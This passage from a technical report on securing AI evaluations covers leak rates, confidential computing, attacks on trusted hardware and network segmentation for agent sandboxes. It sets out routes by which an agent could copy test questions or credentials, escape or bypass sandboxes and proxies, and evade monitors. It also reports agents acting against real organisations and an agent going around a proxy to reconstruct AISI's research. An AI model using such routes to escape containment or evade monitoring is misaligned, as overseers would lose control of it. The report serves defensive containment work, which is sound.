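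| Links between GPUs | Local server and Google Cloud | Any links that extend to other servers |
| Memory bit flips | Workstation cards, some of them in a cloud | Damage by the evaluator's own agents |

### How long a leak takes

The time needed to copy a secret is

time = size / rate.

At an illustrative rate of 1 kilobyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 32 years to copy, and a 32-byte encryption key about 0.03 seconds. The table adds the published rates and a third secret, a set of test questions assumed to be 1 megabyte.

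| Channel | Bytes per second | 32-byte key | 1 MB of test questions | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (side channel) | About 1 | 32 seconds | 12 days | 32,000 years |
| VMScape (side channel) | 32 | 1 second | 9 hours | 990 years |
| Illustrative rate | 1,000 | 0.03 seconds | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| GPU partitions (covert channel) | About 1,060 | 0.03 seconds | 16 minutes | 30 years |
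| Links between GPUs (covert channel) | About 8,800 | 0.004 seconds | 2 minutes | 3.6 years |

The formula leaves out the time needed to set up the leak, find the secret and correct errors. In the Rain tests on idle hosts, the attack took 14.2 hours on average. Setting up the leak took about 11 hours, locating the victim's virtual machine and web server took about 3, and copying the web server's key took less than half an hour. This preparation time may therefore protect small secrets better than the low leak rate does, but even several days of preparation would hardly change the total time needed to copy a terabyte of weights.

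The two fastest rates also require a cooperating sender. To steal weights this way, an attacker would need a program that can read them, and such a program might have an easier way to send them out. An agent in an ordinary sandbox cannot read the weights, but it can usually read at least some of the test's questions. It could send a megabyte of those questions to an accomplice in minutes if both had access to the same vulnerable GPU hardware.

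Weights are therefore fairly safe from direct theft through the published side channels. To copy a terabyte in a year at VMScape's rate, an attacker would need almost 1,000 leaks running at once, each exposing a different part of the weights. Keys and login credentials are at much greater risk. An attacker who steals the key to the stored weights, and can also reach the storage, could download the whole model over an ordinary network in hours.

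An evaluator should protect its smallest secrets most carefully. It can keep long-lived keys off shared hosts and use credentials that expire quickly. A credential that lasts an hour would usually expire before an attack as slow as Rain finished, but not always, since the longest step sometimes took only half an hour. Test questions need similar care if the evaluator wants to reuse them, because an attacker could copy a few through a side channel long before copying the whole set.

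### What the defences remove and cost

| Defence | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Known leaks | New leaks and new combinations of old ones | Often small, but very high for some complete fixes |
| Separate cores for each customer | Direct leaks through a core and its own caches | Leaks through the hypervisor, larger caches and memory | Processor capacity that the provider can't share |
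| Keeping guest memory out of the hypervisor's reach | Most leaks of guest data through the hypervisor | Leaks of the host's own data | Low |
| Whole-server rental | Neighbours from other organisations | Leaks between the evaluator's own guests, and leftovers for the next customer | The price of any unused capacity |
| Clearing memory between users | Leftover data | Leaks between simultaneous users | A delay before reuse |

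Patches are the least burdensome defence against a known leak. The VMScape fix has a minimal effect on performance in common situations, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. But on older processors, a complete software fix for the 2018 flaw behind Rain would mean turning off the hardware support for translating guests' memory addresses. Providers considered the performance loss too great and used partial fixes instead, so the flaw was still useful to an attacker in 2025.

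Processor flaws also continue to appear. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* described a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors in May 2026 that could allow unauthorised access to data. Google had already deployed fixes. Patching is essential, but a fully patched host may still have side channels.

Separating customers by core is a sensible basic rule. Hertogh and colleagues discuss a stricter version in which one half of a core stays idle whenever the hypervisor runs on the other, but this slows the server considerably. Another proposal is to run the hypervisor and the guests on separate cores. This would stop leaks within a core from exposing guests or the host, but nobody has reported how well it performs with several guests.

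Keeping guest memory out of the hypervisor's reach has the best record of the defences against Rain, since it protected AWS's guests with little loss of performance. It does not protect the data the hypervisor itself needs, which an attacker could use to prepare a different attack. Customers can't add this defence to a rented virtual machine, so it is a good reason to prefer a provider that uses it.

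Renting a whole server removes more kinds of leak at once than any other measure here. A cheaper intermediate option is to rent a virtual machine half the largest size, which AWS says does not share the last level of cache with another customer on a typical server with two Intel processors. That machine still depends on the same hypervisor as its neighbour, though, so renting one would not have replaced the protection that worked against Rain.

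Renting a whole server does much less to protect an evaluator from its own agents. The researchers ran every Rain test on hosts reserved for themselves, and on Google Cloud one guest could still read another's key. An agent could try the same if it runs on the same server as the evaluator's login credentials or test answers. The evaluation program and its secrets should therefore be on a different server from the sandboxes, even if the evaluator is the only customer on both.

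## Confidential computing and what it protects

An evaluator who rents whole servers does not share them with other customers, but the provider still controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the building, and can normally read any model weights in a guest's memory. Confidential computing prevents the provider from reading that memory. It also lets a remote customer check what software is running before sending it anything secret.

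AMD's version for server processors is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Both protect whole virtual machines, which are then called confidential virtual machines. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to GPUs.

### From encrypted memory to key release

When a confidential guest starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the guest writes to main memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, so anyone who copied the contents of the memory chips would get only encrypted data (Trask, Messing et al., *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). The processor destroys the key when the guest stops.

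Encryption hides the data from the host but does not by itself stop the host from changing it, so the processor also controls access. AMD's processors keep a table that records who owns each page of memory and what the owner may do with it, and they block the hypervisor from writing to a guest's private pages. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) write in *DDRop* that on Intel's processors, trusted firmware called the TDX module manages the guest's memory tables in place of the hypervisor.

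A remote customer cannot see whether these protections are switched on. A dishonest provider could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Attestation addresses this with a hardware report of what software is running. As each layer of the guest's software loads, the layer before it computes a hash of the new layer, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The report lists these hashes, and the processor signs it with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

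A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what the software does. Customers therefore need source code they can read and a build process that always produces the same file from that code. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare the hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substitute.

The last step is key release. The provider may have stored the encrypted weights for weeks, but they are useless without the decryption key, which the customer keeps until the guest has passed these checks:

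1. The report contains a random number that the customer has just chosen, so the provider cannot reuse an old report.
2. The signature comes from a genuine chip, and the chip's firmware is recent enough.
3. Every hash matches the software that the customer expects.

The customer then sends the key over a connection that only the checked guest can decrypt.

The customer still has to trust all the software inside the guest and the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level firmware is closed source. Trask and colleagues argue that the guarantee is strong because the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break it. This argument is weaker if one company is both. AWS also offers attestation, and Wilson describes hosts that no AWS employee can log in to, but AWS designs the Nitro hardware itself.

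### GPUs, servers and racks

SEV-SNP and TDX protect main memory, but during inference the weights are mostly in the GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's confidential mode works with TDX. The GPU starts in a protected state and produces its own attestation report, which the customer checks together with the processor's. Encryption protects data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same server. The GPU's own memory is protected by access control instead of encryption, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026).

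Support for multiple GPUs depends on the GPU generation. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, one customer takes all the GPUs in a server, so nobody else can use the links between them. On the newer B300, the provider can divide a server's eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and rent them to different customers. Yin and Wang ran two confidential guests with two GPUs each at the same time, and each guest could see only its own pair. They also started guests with four GPUs, but software problems kept them from running computations on four or eight. Asad and Grunseid ran models on all eight GPUs of a B200 server.

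Attestation does not fully cover these groups. The Fabric Manager, which is software on the host, sets up the groups and determines where traffic on the GPU links can go. The customer can check that the links are working but cannot check the Fabric Manager or its settings. A confidential guest with one GPU and no links does not have this problem.

Jobs that span several servers are harder to run in confidential mode because it blocks direct transfers between a network card and a GPU's memory. Large clusters normally use these transfers for speed; without them, data has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows inference. A new standard, TDISP, would bring the network card inside the protected boundary, but it was not yet available on their system. NVIDIA has announced confidential computing across whole racks of 72 GPUs with its Vera Rubin generation,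 but neither study tested a rack.

An evaluator may be able to avoid the problem by using GPUs with more memory. In the invented example, each copy of the model took four servers. Its weights take up roughly 1,560 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for eight B200s, but eight B300s have about 2,290 gigabytes, leaving some 730 for working memory. Each copy could then fit inside one server, although duplicate weights would take up more of the evaluator's total memory.

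### How much slower inference becomes

Confidential mode hardly slows calculation. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data, because every transfer between the CPU and the GPU, however small, takes extra time. Software for serving language models makes many small transfers and normally avoids waiting for them by calculating at the same time, but confidential mode prevents much of this overlap.

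The table gives the loss in output speed. The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid and the B300 figures from Yin and Wang.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Loss | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 B200 | 34–39% | Standard software |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 billion | 1 B300 | 28% | Standard software |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 1 B300 | 13% | Standard software |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1 B200 | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Adapted software |
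| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion | 1 B200 | 2–3% | Standard software that never used overlap |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | 4 B200 | 1.5% | Adapted software |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | 8 B200 | About 3% | Adapted software |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 8 B200 | 2–11% | Adapted software, longest to shortest inputs |

The software affects the loss much more than the size of the model does. With several GPUs, the remaining loss comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between them, so spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs increases the loss. Short outputs also increase it. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14% when its outputs were only 256 tokens long.

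Some of the most favourable figures can understate how much confidential mode slows a server. Yin and Wang changed one scheduling setting for Qwen3.6-27B and raised its speed in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining slowdown at about 1%, but that compares it with an ordinary server using the same setting, which slows ordinary servers too. An ordinary server with its best setting reached 4,522 tokens per second, so a customer who switched to confidential mode would still lose 9%.

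Both pairs of researchers work at confidential computing companies, and most of the B300 figures come from single runs. However, they also published large losses with standard software, which makes the small losses more believable. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5% for their own system, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it.

Agent evaluations should be near the low end of the range, since agents read long inputs and write a lot. The evaluator in the example would need about 1,300 accelerator-hours on top of the original 43,000 to make up for a 3% loss, or about 17,000 if poorly configured software caused a 28% loss. Loading can also be slow. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load on a confidential B300 with the default method, and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang rewrote the loader.

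### A guest that can still reach out

Confidential computing protects a guest from its host, but it does not protect the host from the guest, or the internet from either. An agent inside a confidential guest has much the same ways to escape as an agent inside an ordinary one, because the guest still has a network connection and still sends requests to the hypervisor and to emulated devices. Asad and Grunseid ran their confidential guests under QEMU, the program in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found a new flaw during the Trail of Bits test.

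The agent may also be harder to notice. Providers can inspect an ordinary guest's memory for malicious programs or save a copy of it after an incident, but they can monitor a confidential guest only from outside, through signals such as network traffic and processor use. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also disables detailed GPU profiling, because the profiler could leak protected data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists monitoring tools that respect confidential boundaries among projects that still need work.

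The evaluator therefore has to do the monitoring. The evaluation program can still record every command the agent sends, but it should run in a separate guest, because an agent with administrator rights could switch off a monitor in its own guest. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help. If a model tried to alter its sandbox or its own weights, they suggest, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems too optimistic. The processor measures software as it loads, so a change to a running program would not alter the report unless something measured the program again.

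In the invented example, confidential computing would not stop an agent from escaping any of the 2,000 sandboxes. An agent that escaped could crash the host or use its network connection. It would have trouble reading other customers' memory if they ran confidential guests of their own, but those customers, not the evaluator, would have provided that protection.

Confidential computing helps protect an evaluation from the cloud provider, which could no longer read the model's weights through the hypervisor. The evaluator could also protect the test questions by running the sandboxes as containers inside large confidential guests. The shared package mirror, login service and storage would remain outside those guests, so the provider could read anything that reached them unencrypted. Even a list of the packages an agent requested might reveal what the test was about.

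Confidential computing would do little to stop evaluations on the same machine from affecting one another. Containers in the same confidential guest still share a kernel, and separate guests still compete for processor time. Attestation would at least give the evaluator evidence that every guest started with the same software, which rules out one possible cause of inconsistent scores.

### Evaluations between parties who distrust each other

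Confidential computing is most useful in AI evaluation when the developer wants to hide the weights from the evaluator and the evaluator wants to hide the questions from the developer. Normally the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's interface, where the developer could read them, and relies on the developer's promise not to keep them. Even an honest developer might accidentally include them in its training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. The alternative is to give the evaluator the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

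A confidential guest can hold both parties' secrets, the model weights and the test questions. The parties agree on the software, independently check the attestation report, and then send in their secrets. The guest runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed this as one of several arrangements for private benchmarks.

In 2024, OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran a very small first trial with the UK's AISI and Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in place, and that each party could approve or refuse every computation. According to Trask and colleagues, the model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the data were five rows of biology questions. The trial therefore tested the procedure without putting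 either party's valuable secrets at risk.

Google, OpenMined and several evaluation organisations then ran a more realistic pilot, which Trask and colleagues published in November 2026. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons. The test ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, inside a guest protected by TDX. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions and graded the decrypted answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of private questions against the same model.

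Both sides may also want to hide their code, but hidden code could copy the other party's secret out of the guest. The proposed solution lets each party black out parts of its program, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic mathematical operations and nothing that can send data over a network.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Google's inference code used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict it to the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the guest's operating system and get identical hashes, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google, the party AVERI wanted to hide the questions from, thus owned the model, the cloud and part of the checking process. The pilot gives good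 protection against the questions accidentally leaking into training data, but much less against deliberate attempts by Google to read them.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. Outside evaluators already have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A confidential evaluation will fit that schedule only if the parties agree on the contract and the software beforehand.

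A design presented at the ICML conference in 2026, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, goes beyond questions and answers. Its starting point is that some safety properties, such as a capability that the model has learned to suppress, may be visible only in the model's internal computations. Developers refuse to give outsiders access to these because they could reveal trade secrets. The design has three parts:

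- Confidential computing keeps the weights and the evaluator's methods in a protected environment.
- A standard interface gives the evaluator analytical signals from inside the model without the raw weights.
- A controlled exit checks and limits what the evaluator can take away.

The controlled exit is necessary because encryption does not limit what legitimate results reveal. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's architecture from only the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Lampson's legitimate channels pose the same problem. A strict limit on what results can reveal protects the developer better but leaves the evaluator with less evidence.

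The design is still a proposal. It offers three deployment options that divide trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. The paper describes the confidential hardware as ready for production, but says the interface still needs to be built and tested, and suggests a pilot facility. *AI Security Priorities* calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. The two judgements are compatible because a customer can rent the hardware today but may have to build much of the key management and logging around it.

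### Attacks from the provider's position

Most attacks on confidential computing start with the attacker already in control of the host, which is usually the goal of an ordinary attack. Confidential computing is designed to protect against such an attacker, whereas an ordinary virtual machine isn't expected to.

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | The server's hardware | Access to protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
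| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | The server's hardware | Broke Intel SGX's protection |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | The server's hardware | Broke TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's GPU attestation |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Host software | Ran code inside SEV-SNP guests |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Host software | Read and changed SEV-SNP guests' memory, forged attestation reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Host software, plus brief access to the hardware | Read a TDX guest's memory and forged reports; also interfered with SEV-SNP guests |
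| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Read and changed SEV-SNP guests' memory, forged reports |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | Read data from SEV-SNP guests, including a disk encryption key |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole guests. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM affected every DDR4 server using the technologies in question. TEE.fail extended the threat to current DDR5 servers. Its discoverers, quoted by SecurityWeek, explained that NVIDIA's confidential mode uses the processor's confidential virtual machine as its "trust anchor", so breaking the processor's protection also broke the GPU's attestation.

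Intel and AMD responded to all three physical attacks of 2025 by saying that such attacks are out of scope. Intel maintains this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also says it plans no fix, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

This is consistent with AMD's published design, but it leaves out an attacker that many customers would expect the technology to stop. Providers offer confidential computing as protection from themselves, yet they have physical access to the servers. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, named maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware and said the attack leaves no trace. The parts for DDRop cost $159, which even RAND's weakest attackers could easily afford. Getting to the server is the difficult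 part, so the realistic attackers are insiders, people in the supply chain and governments.

Mior and Skyfall need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes Mior as a software-only attack. Its discoverers at ETH Zurich changed the server's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, but they argue that AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior, the memory attack, worked in all 1,000 attempts on one current AMD processor. The researchers believe two earlier generations may also be vulnerable but could not test them. The evidence for Skyfall is somewhat weaker, because its discoverers altered the test guest to make the encryption key easier to capture.

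AMD lists processor firmware to address Mior and a processor update to address Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. Server makers also need new platform firmware, which AMD planned to supply in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. They then have to pass it on to the providers who run the servers, so some hosts will probably remain exposed for a while after publication. A customer can refuse to release keys to a processor with old firmware, at least for the parts that the attestation report covers.

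Attacks of this kind keep recurring, which is a reason not to assume that one successful patch solves the problem. Mior was separate from Fabricked, and the Fabricked fix did not stop it. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that StackWarp had already affected five generations of AMD processors in January. Moving to Intel would not remove the risk either. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software in the same week that Mior and Skyfall became public.

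Confidential computing is still a considerable improvement for an evaluator who trusts the provider but worries about a remote intruder. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor can read ordinary guests immediately, but needs another flaw or physical access to the datacentre to read a patched confidential guest.

Forged attestation reports are particularly harmful when the two parties to an evaluation distrust each other, because both release their secrets on the strength of the report. If the developer owns the datacentre, as Google did in the pilot, it has the kind of physical access that Intel and AMD do not promise to protect against, so a datacentre that belongs to neither party is a better choice. The evaluator can also use new questions for each test, so that one leak spoils only one set. The developer cannot replace its weights in this way, so it will probably be the harder party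 to persuade.

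## Dividing networks, accelerator links and credentials

A guest with an open network connection can send out anything it can read, however well the hypervisor or processor protects its memory. Segmentation limits this risk by dividing networks, accelerator links and credentials so that each workload can reach only the systems it needs. The virtual machine boundary, by contrast, separates a workload from others on the same host.

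Either the sandbox or the network boundary can fail while the other works. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) writes that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle works for Vercel, which sells such controls, but AISI's experience supports the point. During a cyber test in 2026, its agents acted against real people and organisations without escaping their sandbox. CyberScoop reported that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents did not need to escape.

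### Why reach is transitive

A list of permitted connections shows only single steps, but several steps together can lead somewhere that no rule mentions:

sandbox → package mirror → internet

This is Lampson's transitivity rule applied to a network. The chain ends at the mirror if the mirror only serves files copied in beforehand. An evaluator can find such chains by listing every system the sandbox can contact, then every system those can contact, until the list stops growing. For each connection, the evaluator then checks what the second system will do at the first one's request.

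A chain can also connect one sandbox to another within the same evaluation. In the invented example, a network filter can block all direct traffic between the 2,000 sandboxes, but they can still pass files to one another if they can all read and write the same cache.

Some chains avoid the sandbox altogether. Several model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, which a model can use during a test:

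model → provider's search tool → internet

The sandbox's network rules do not affect this route. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises users to treat such a tool as giving the agent network access and to leave it off in high-risk evaluations, unless the evaluation is about the tool. Even if an evaluator correctly reports that the sandbox had no internet, the agent may still have had access through the tool.

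A permitted destination can also allow more than the evaluator intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files inside a virtual machine. The network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs, and an outside party showed that files could be sent through it to somebody else's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked correctly, but the filter passed the traffic because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats permission to reach a site as permission to do everything the site allows, which is a much better basis for reviewing a list of permitted sites than their names.

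### Ordinary networks

Cloud providers give each customer a virtual network, which behaves like a private network although its traffic uses shared cables and switches. Software on the host, or the network card, tracks which virtual network each packet belongs to and delivers it only there. An evaluator can separate its own systems further, for example by putting sandboxes and model servers on different networks and permitting very few connections between them.

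Outbound internet traffic also needs a filter. An agent with administrator rights can change any filter inside its own guest, so the filter has to run outside it. When a customer limits a Vercel sandbox to certain sites, the firewall on the host reads the site's name from the unencrypted start of each connection and checks both the name and the IP address against the rules. In one of Hawk's configurations, the microVM has no network card. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a relay carries each connection to a proxy outside the microVM, and the proxy allows connections only to the named sites.

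Default network access varies a lot between products. Deno's sandboxes allow all outgoing traffic unless the customer sets a list of permitted sites. By default, a Hawk sandbox can contact only the cluster's name server (which translates site names into addresses) and the other containers in the same run. Both defaults are documented, but someone who moved a test from Hawk to Deno without changing any settings would give it access to the whole internet.

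Name servers are a common gap, because a program that may contact a site by name usually needs to look the name up. If an E2B customer permits any site by name, E2B also permits all traffic, not just lookups, to a public name server run by Google. The customer can choose other name servers or none, but has to know about the setting. Tuttle lists other gaps, such as a filter that treats an empty list as permission for everything, and two components that interpret the same site name differently. A hypervisor cannot prevent any of these errors.

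Custom filters deserve particular suspicion. Anthropic found that the hypervisors and gVisor in its products were reliable, and that the part that failed in the Cowork case was a proxy it had written itself. This is one company's experience, but the reason applies more widely, because a new proxy has not been through the years of attacks and repairs that a widely used hypervisor has.

At its stricter level, Hawk's filter normally lets an agent send a named site only the kinds of request used for downloading. The agent can then download a package but cannot upload a file in the usual way. METR points out that the address of a download request can also carry data. The filter therefore makes large transfers harder but would not reliably stop an agent from sending out a short secret.

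Limiting when a sandbox can use the network is often easier than limiting what it can send or receive. Tuttle suggests letting a sandbox install packages during a trusted setup stage and removing its network access before any untrusted code runs. This suits evaluations whose required packages are known in advance, but not tests of whether the agent can find and install the right software by itself.

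### Accelerator networks

The fast links between accelerators are often separate from the ordinary network, so an outbound filter there does not cover them. Large evaluations depend on these links because the chips that hold one copy of a model must exchange intermediate results for every token.

InfiniBand, a common network for this purpose, can be divided into partitions. Each packet carries a number called a partition key, and the receiving port rejects any packet whose key is not on its list. A central program, the subnet manager, distributes the lists. A port can be a full or limited member of a partition, and limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other. A provider can therefore make a storage server a full member and its customers limited members. The customers cannot contact each other directly, but they share the storage server, so transitive reach applies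 to it as it does to a package mirror.

A partition key labels traffic but does not encrypt it, so the separation depends on who controls the lists and who checks them. A customer who rents a whole server without a hypervisor usually has administrator rights over everything that runs on it, so the provider has to enforce the partitions in the switches or in parts of the network card that the customer cannot change. Some providers use a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, which applies the rules outside the server's control. AWS's Nitro cards do a similar job.

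The case for renting whole servers depends partly on where the provider enforces its network rules, so an evaluator should ask. Enforcing them on a data processing unit (DPU) is a good option, although the DPU's software then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

An NVLink domain is a group of GPUs that NVLink connects directly, so that a program on one GPU can use another's memory if it has permission. In a server with eight GPUs, the domain usually ends at the server. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system, it covers a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 servers. A customer who rents one of those servers gets four GPUs and shares the domain with the other 17. The operator can divide the domain into partitions, but the customer has to trust the management software that sets them up, as with the Fabric Manager in confidential computing. Partitions also do not necessarily stop leaks that arise when programs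 compete for the same link.

### Storage and shared services

A network rule can permit or block a connection to a storage system, but it usually can't filter requests by file. If the model's weights, the test questions and the results are all in one system, the separation between them depends on that system's permissions. In Hawk, according to METR's *Security*, a service called the token broker exchanges a run's login for temporary credentials tied to one job, so the run should be able to open only its own part of the storage.

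Other shared services need either a separate copy for each evaluation or a very narrow function. The package mirror was the route out in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, after which the company redesigned its evaluation network. Hawk lets a task's author put hidden answers in a container with no network access. The evaluation program can still reach that container through the cluster's management system to grade the run, but the agent cannot reach it over the network, even if the agent's container has internet access.

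The typical gap is a rule that restricts traffic in only one direction. Hawk keeps runs apart by restricting what each sandbox may contact. METR warns that these restrictions are enforced at the sending end and that the shared area where the sandboxes run is not a boundary, so a workload with different outgoing rules might not be blocked. Amazon's engineers found such a gap when an unrelated workload ran commands inside sandboxes whose own outgoing traffic was blocked.

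### Credentials and the management system

A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder rights. An agent that obtains one may not need to exploit any software flaw, because its requests pass as legitimate on the network and at the receiving service. Credentials for the provider's management system are the most dangerous, because an attacker with enough rights there could rewrite the network rules, copy stored data or start a new machine in another segment.

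The best protection is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. Cloud machines can often fetch credentials from a local address called the metadata service. Hawk blocks its sandboxes from using this service, whatever the task's settings, and also keeps the model provider's keys out of them. If a task needs to log in to an outside site, a proxy can add the credential after the request leaves the sandbox, and Vercel offers the same function. The agent can still misuse the access during the run, but it never receives the key, so it normally can't copy it for later use.

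AISI tested this layer on its AWS research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that AISI staff spent two weeks in 2026 using several models to search a staging copy for errors. The models started with the access of an ordinary researcher. One found a five-step chain that led to other users' data and running work, using less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The same flaw existed in the production system, and AISI has since fixed it.

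An outside attacker would first have to obtain a researcher's access, and a sandboxed agent should not have it either. The test is still strong evidence that separation between teams within an organisation can fail without anyone noticing. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, and a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials.

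Hawk's documentation describes similar weaknesses. The token broker can require proof that a request comes from the job whose storage it names, but this requirement is off by default. Hawk then records a missing or incorrect proof but may still issue the credentials if the user has the necessary rights. An attacker who took over the evaluation program could also change the network policies that confine its sandboxes.

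### AISI's toolkit and METR's Hawk

AISI released its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025. The accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it can run code), host isolation (how hard it is to escape to the machine underneath), and network isolation (contact with other systems). AISI provides a Docker Compose plugin for getting started, a Kubernetes plugin for larger and more complex environments, and a plugin for Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, for high-risk tests.

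Rating each kind of isolation separately is more useful than using a single scale from weak to strong. A test of how an agent handles hostile web pages needs internet access, so it should have few tools and a strong host boundary. A test that only runs short mathematical programs can do without any network, and may then need less protection on the host. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the related point that "the delegation list is the security property, not the word 'container.'" The slides show the same tool starting one container with the host's entire file system and another with a read-only folder and no network.

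The network access a sandbox needs also depends on where the model is called from. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no route to the model. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration*, which documents another evaluation program, describes tests in which agents inside sandboxes need to reach the model server. Untrusted code must then have a permitted path to that server, and the evaluator has to restrict that path to inference requests.

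METR built Hawk on top of Inspect. Users launch tasks together as an "eval set" and choose between two levels of isolation:

| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on network access | The author of each task | The person who configures the eval set |
| What the agent's code runs on | Usually an ordinary container | gVisor or a microVM |
| Privileges | Those the task requests, within Hawk's limits | Reduced, even for an administrator inside the sandbox |
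| Task that needs a GPU | Ordinary container | Refused, unless the user makes an exception |

Changing who decides on network access is probably the most valuable part. An evaluator may run hundreds of tasks by different authors, and at the standard level each author can open the sandbox to the internet. At the strict level, a single list applies, and Hawk rejects any task configured for internet access if that list is empty. It also will not start a run if any strict control is unavailable. METR recommends the strict level for every evaluation that can run on it, but the standard level is the default unless the operator has changed it.

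None of Hawk's stronger runtimes can pass a GPU through to a sandbox, so a task that needs one, such as training a small model, has to run in an ordinary container. METR suggests compensating by removing internet access, monitoring more closely or using dedicated machines.

Strong isolation can also affect evaluation results. In one of Hawk's microVM configurations, a loop running on half a processor started about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 in a less restricted configuration. The difference disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once. Hawk also shuts down a microVM that has moved more than about 8 gibibytes of data in and out. An agent with a time limit might fail a task for either reason, so evaluators should use the same configuration for every model they compare.

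Hawk does not test its isolation before a run. METR tells users to read the final network settings themselves and confirm that the settings contain only what they intended. This check finds mistakes in the settings but not errors in the software that enforces them.

### What an agent learned inside a closed sandbox

Blocking connections does not remove the information already inside a sandbox. In AISI's experiment, the agent OpenClaw identified AISI and its cloud provider. AISI reports that the agent also worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings and reconstructed how AISI routes and authenticates its requests to models. A single request to an internal interface returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to put together an accurate timeline of AISI's research.

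AISI tried to hide these details after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover them. AISI once added a proxy to conceal its internal addresses, and the agent went around it. A proxy is a boundary only if a program cannot avoid it, not if the program is merely expected to use it.

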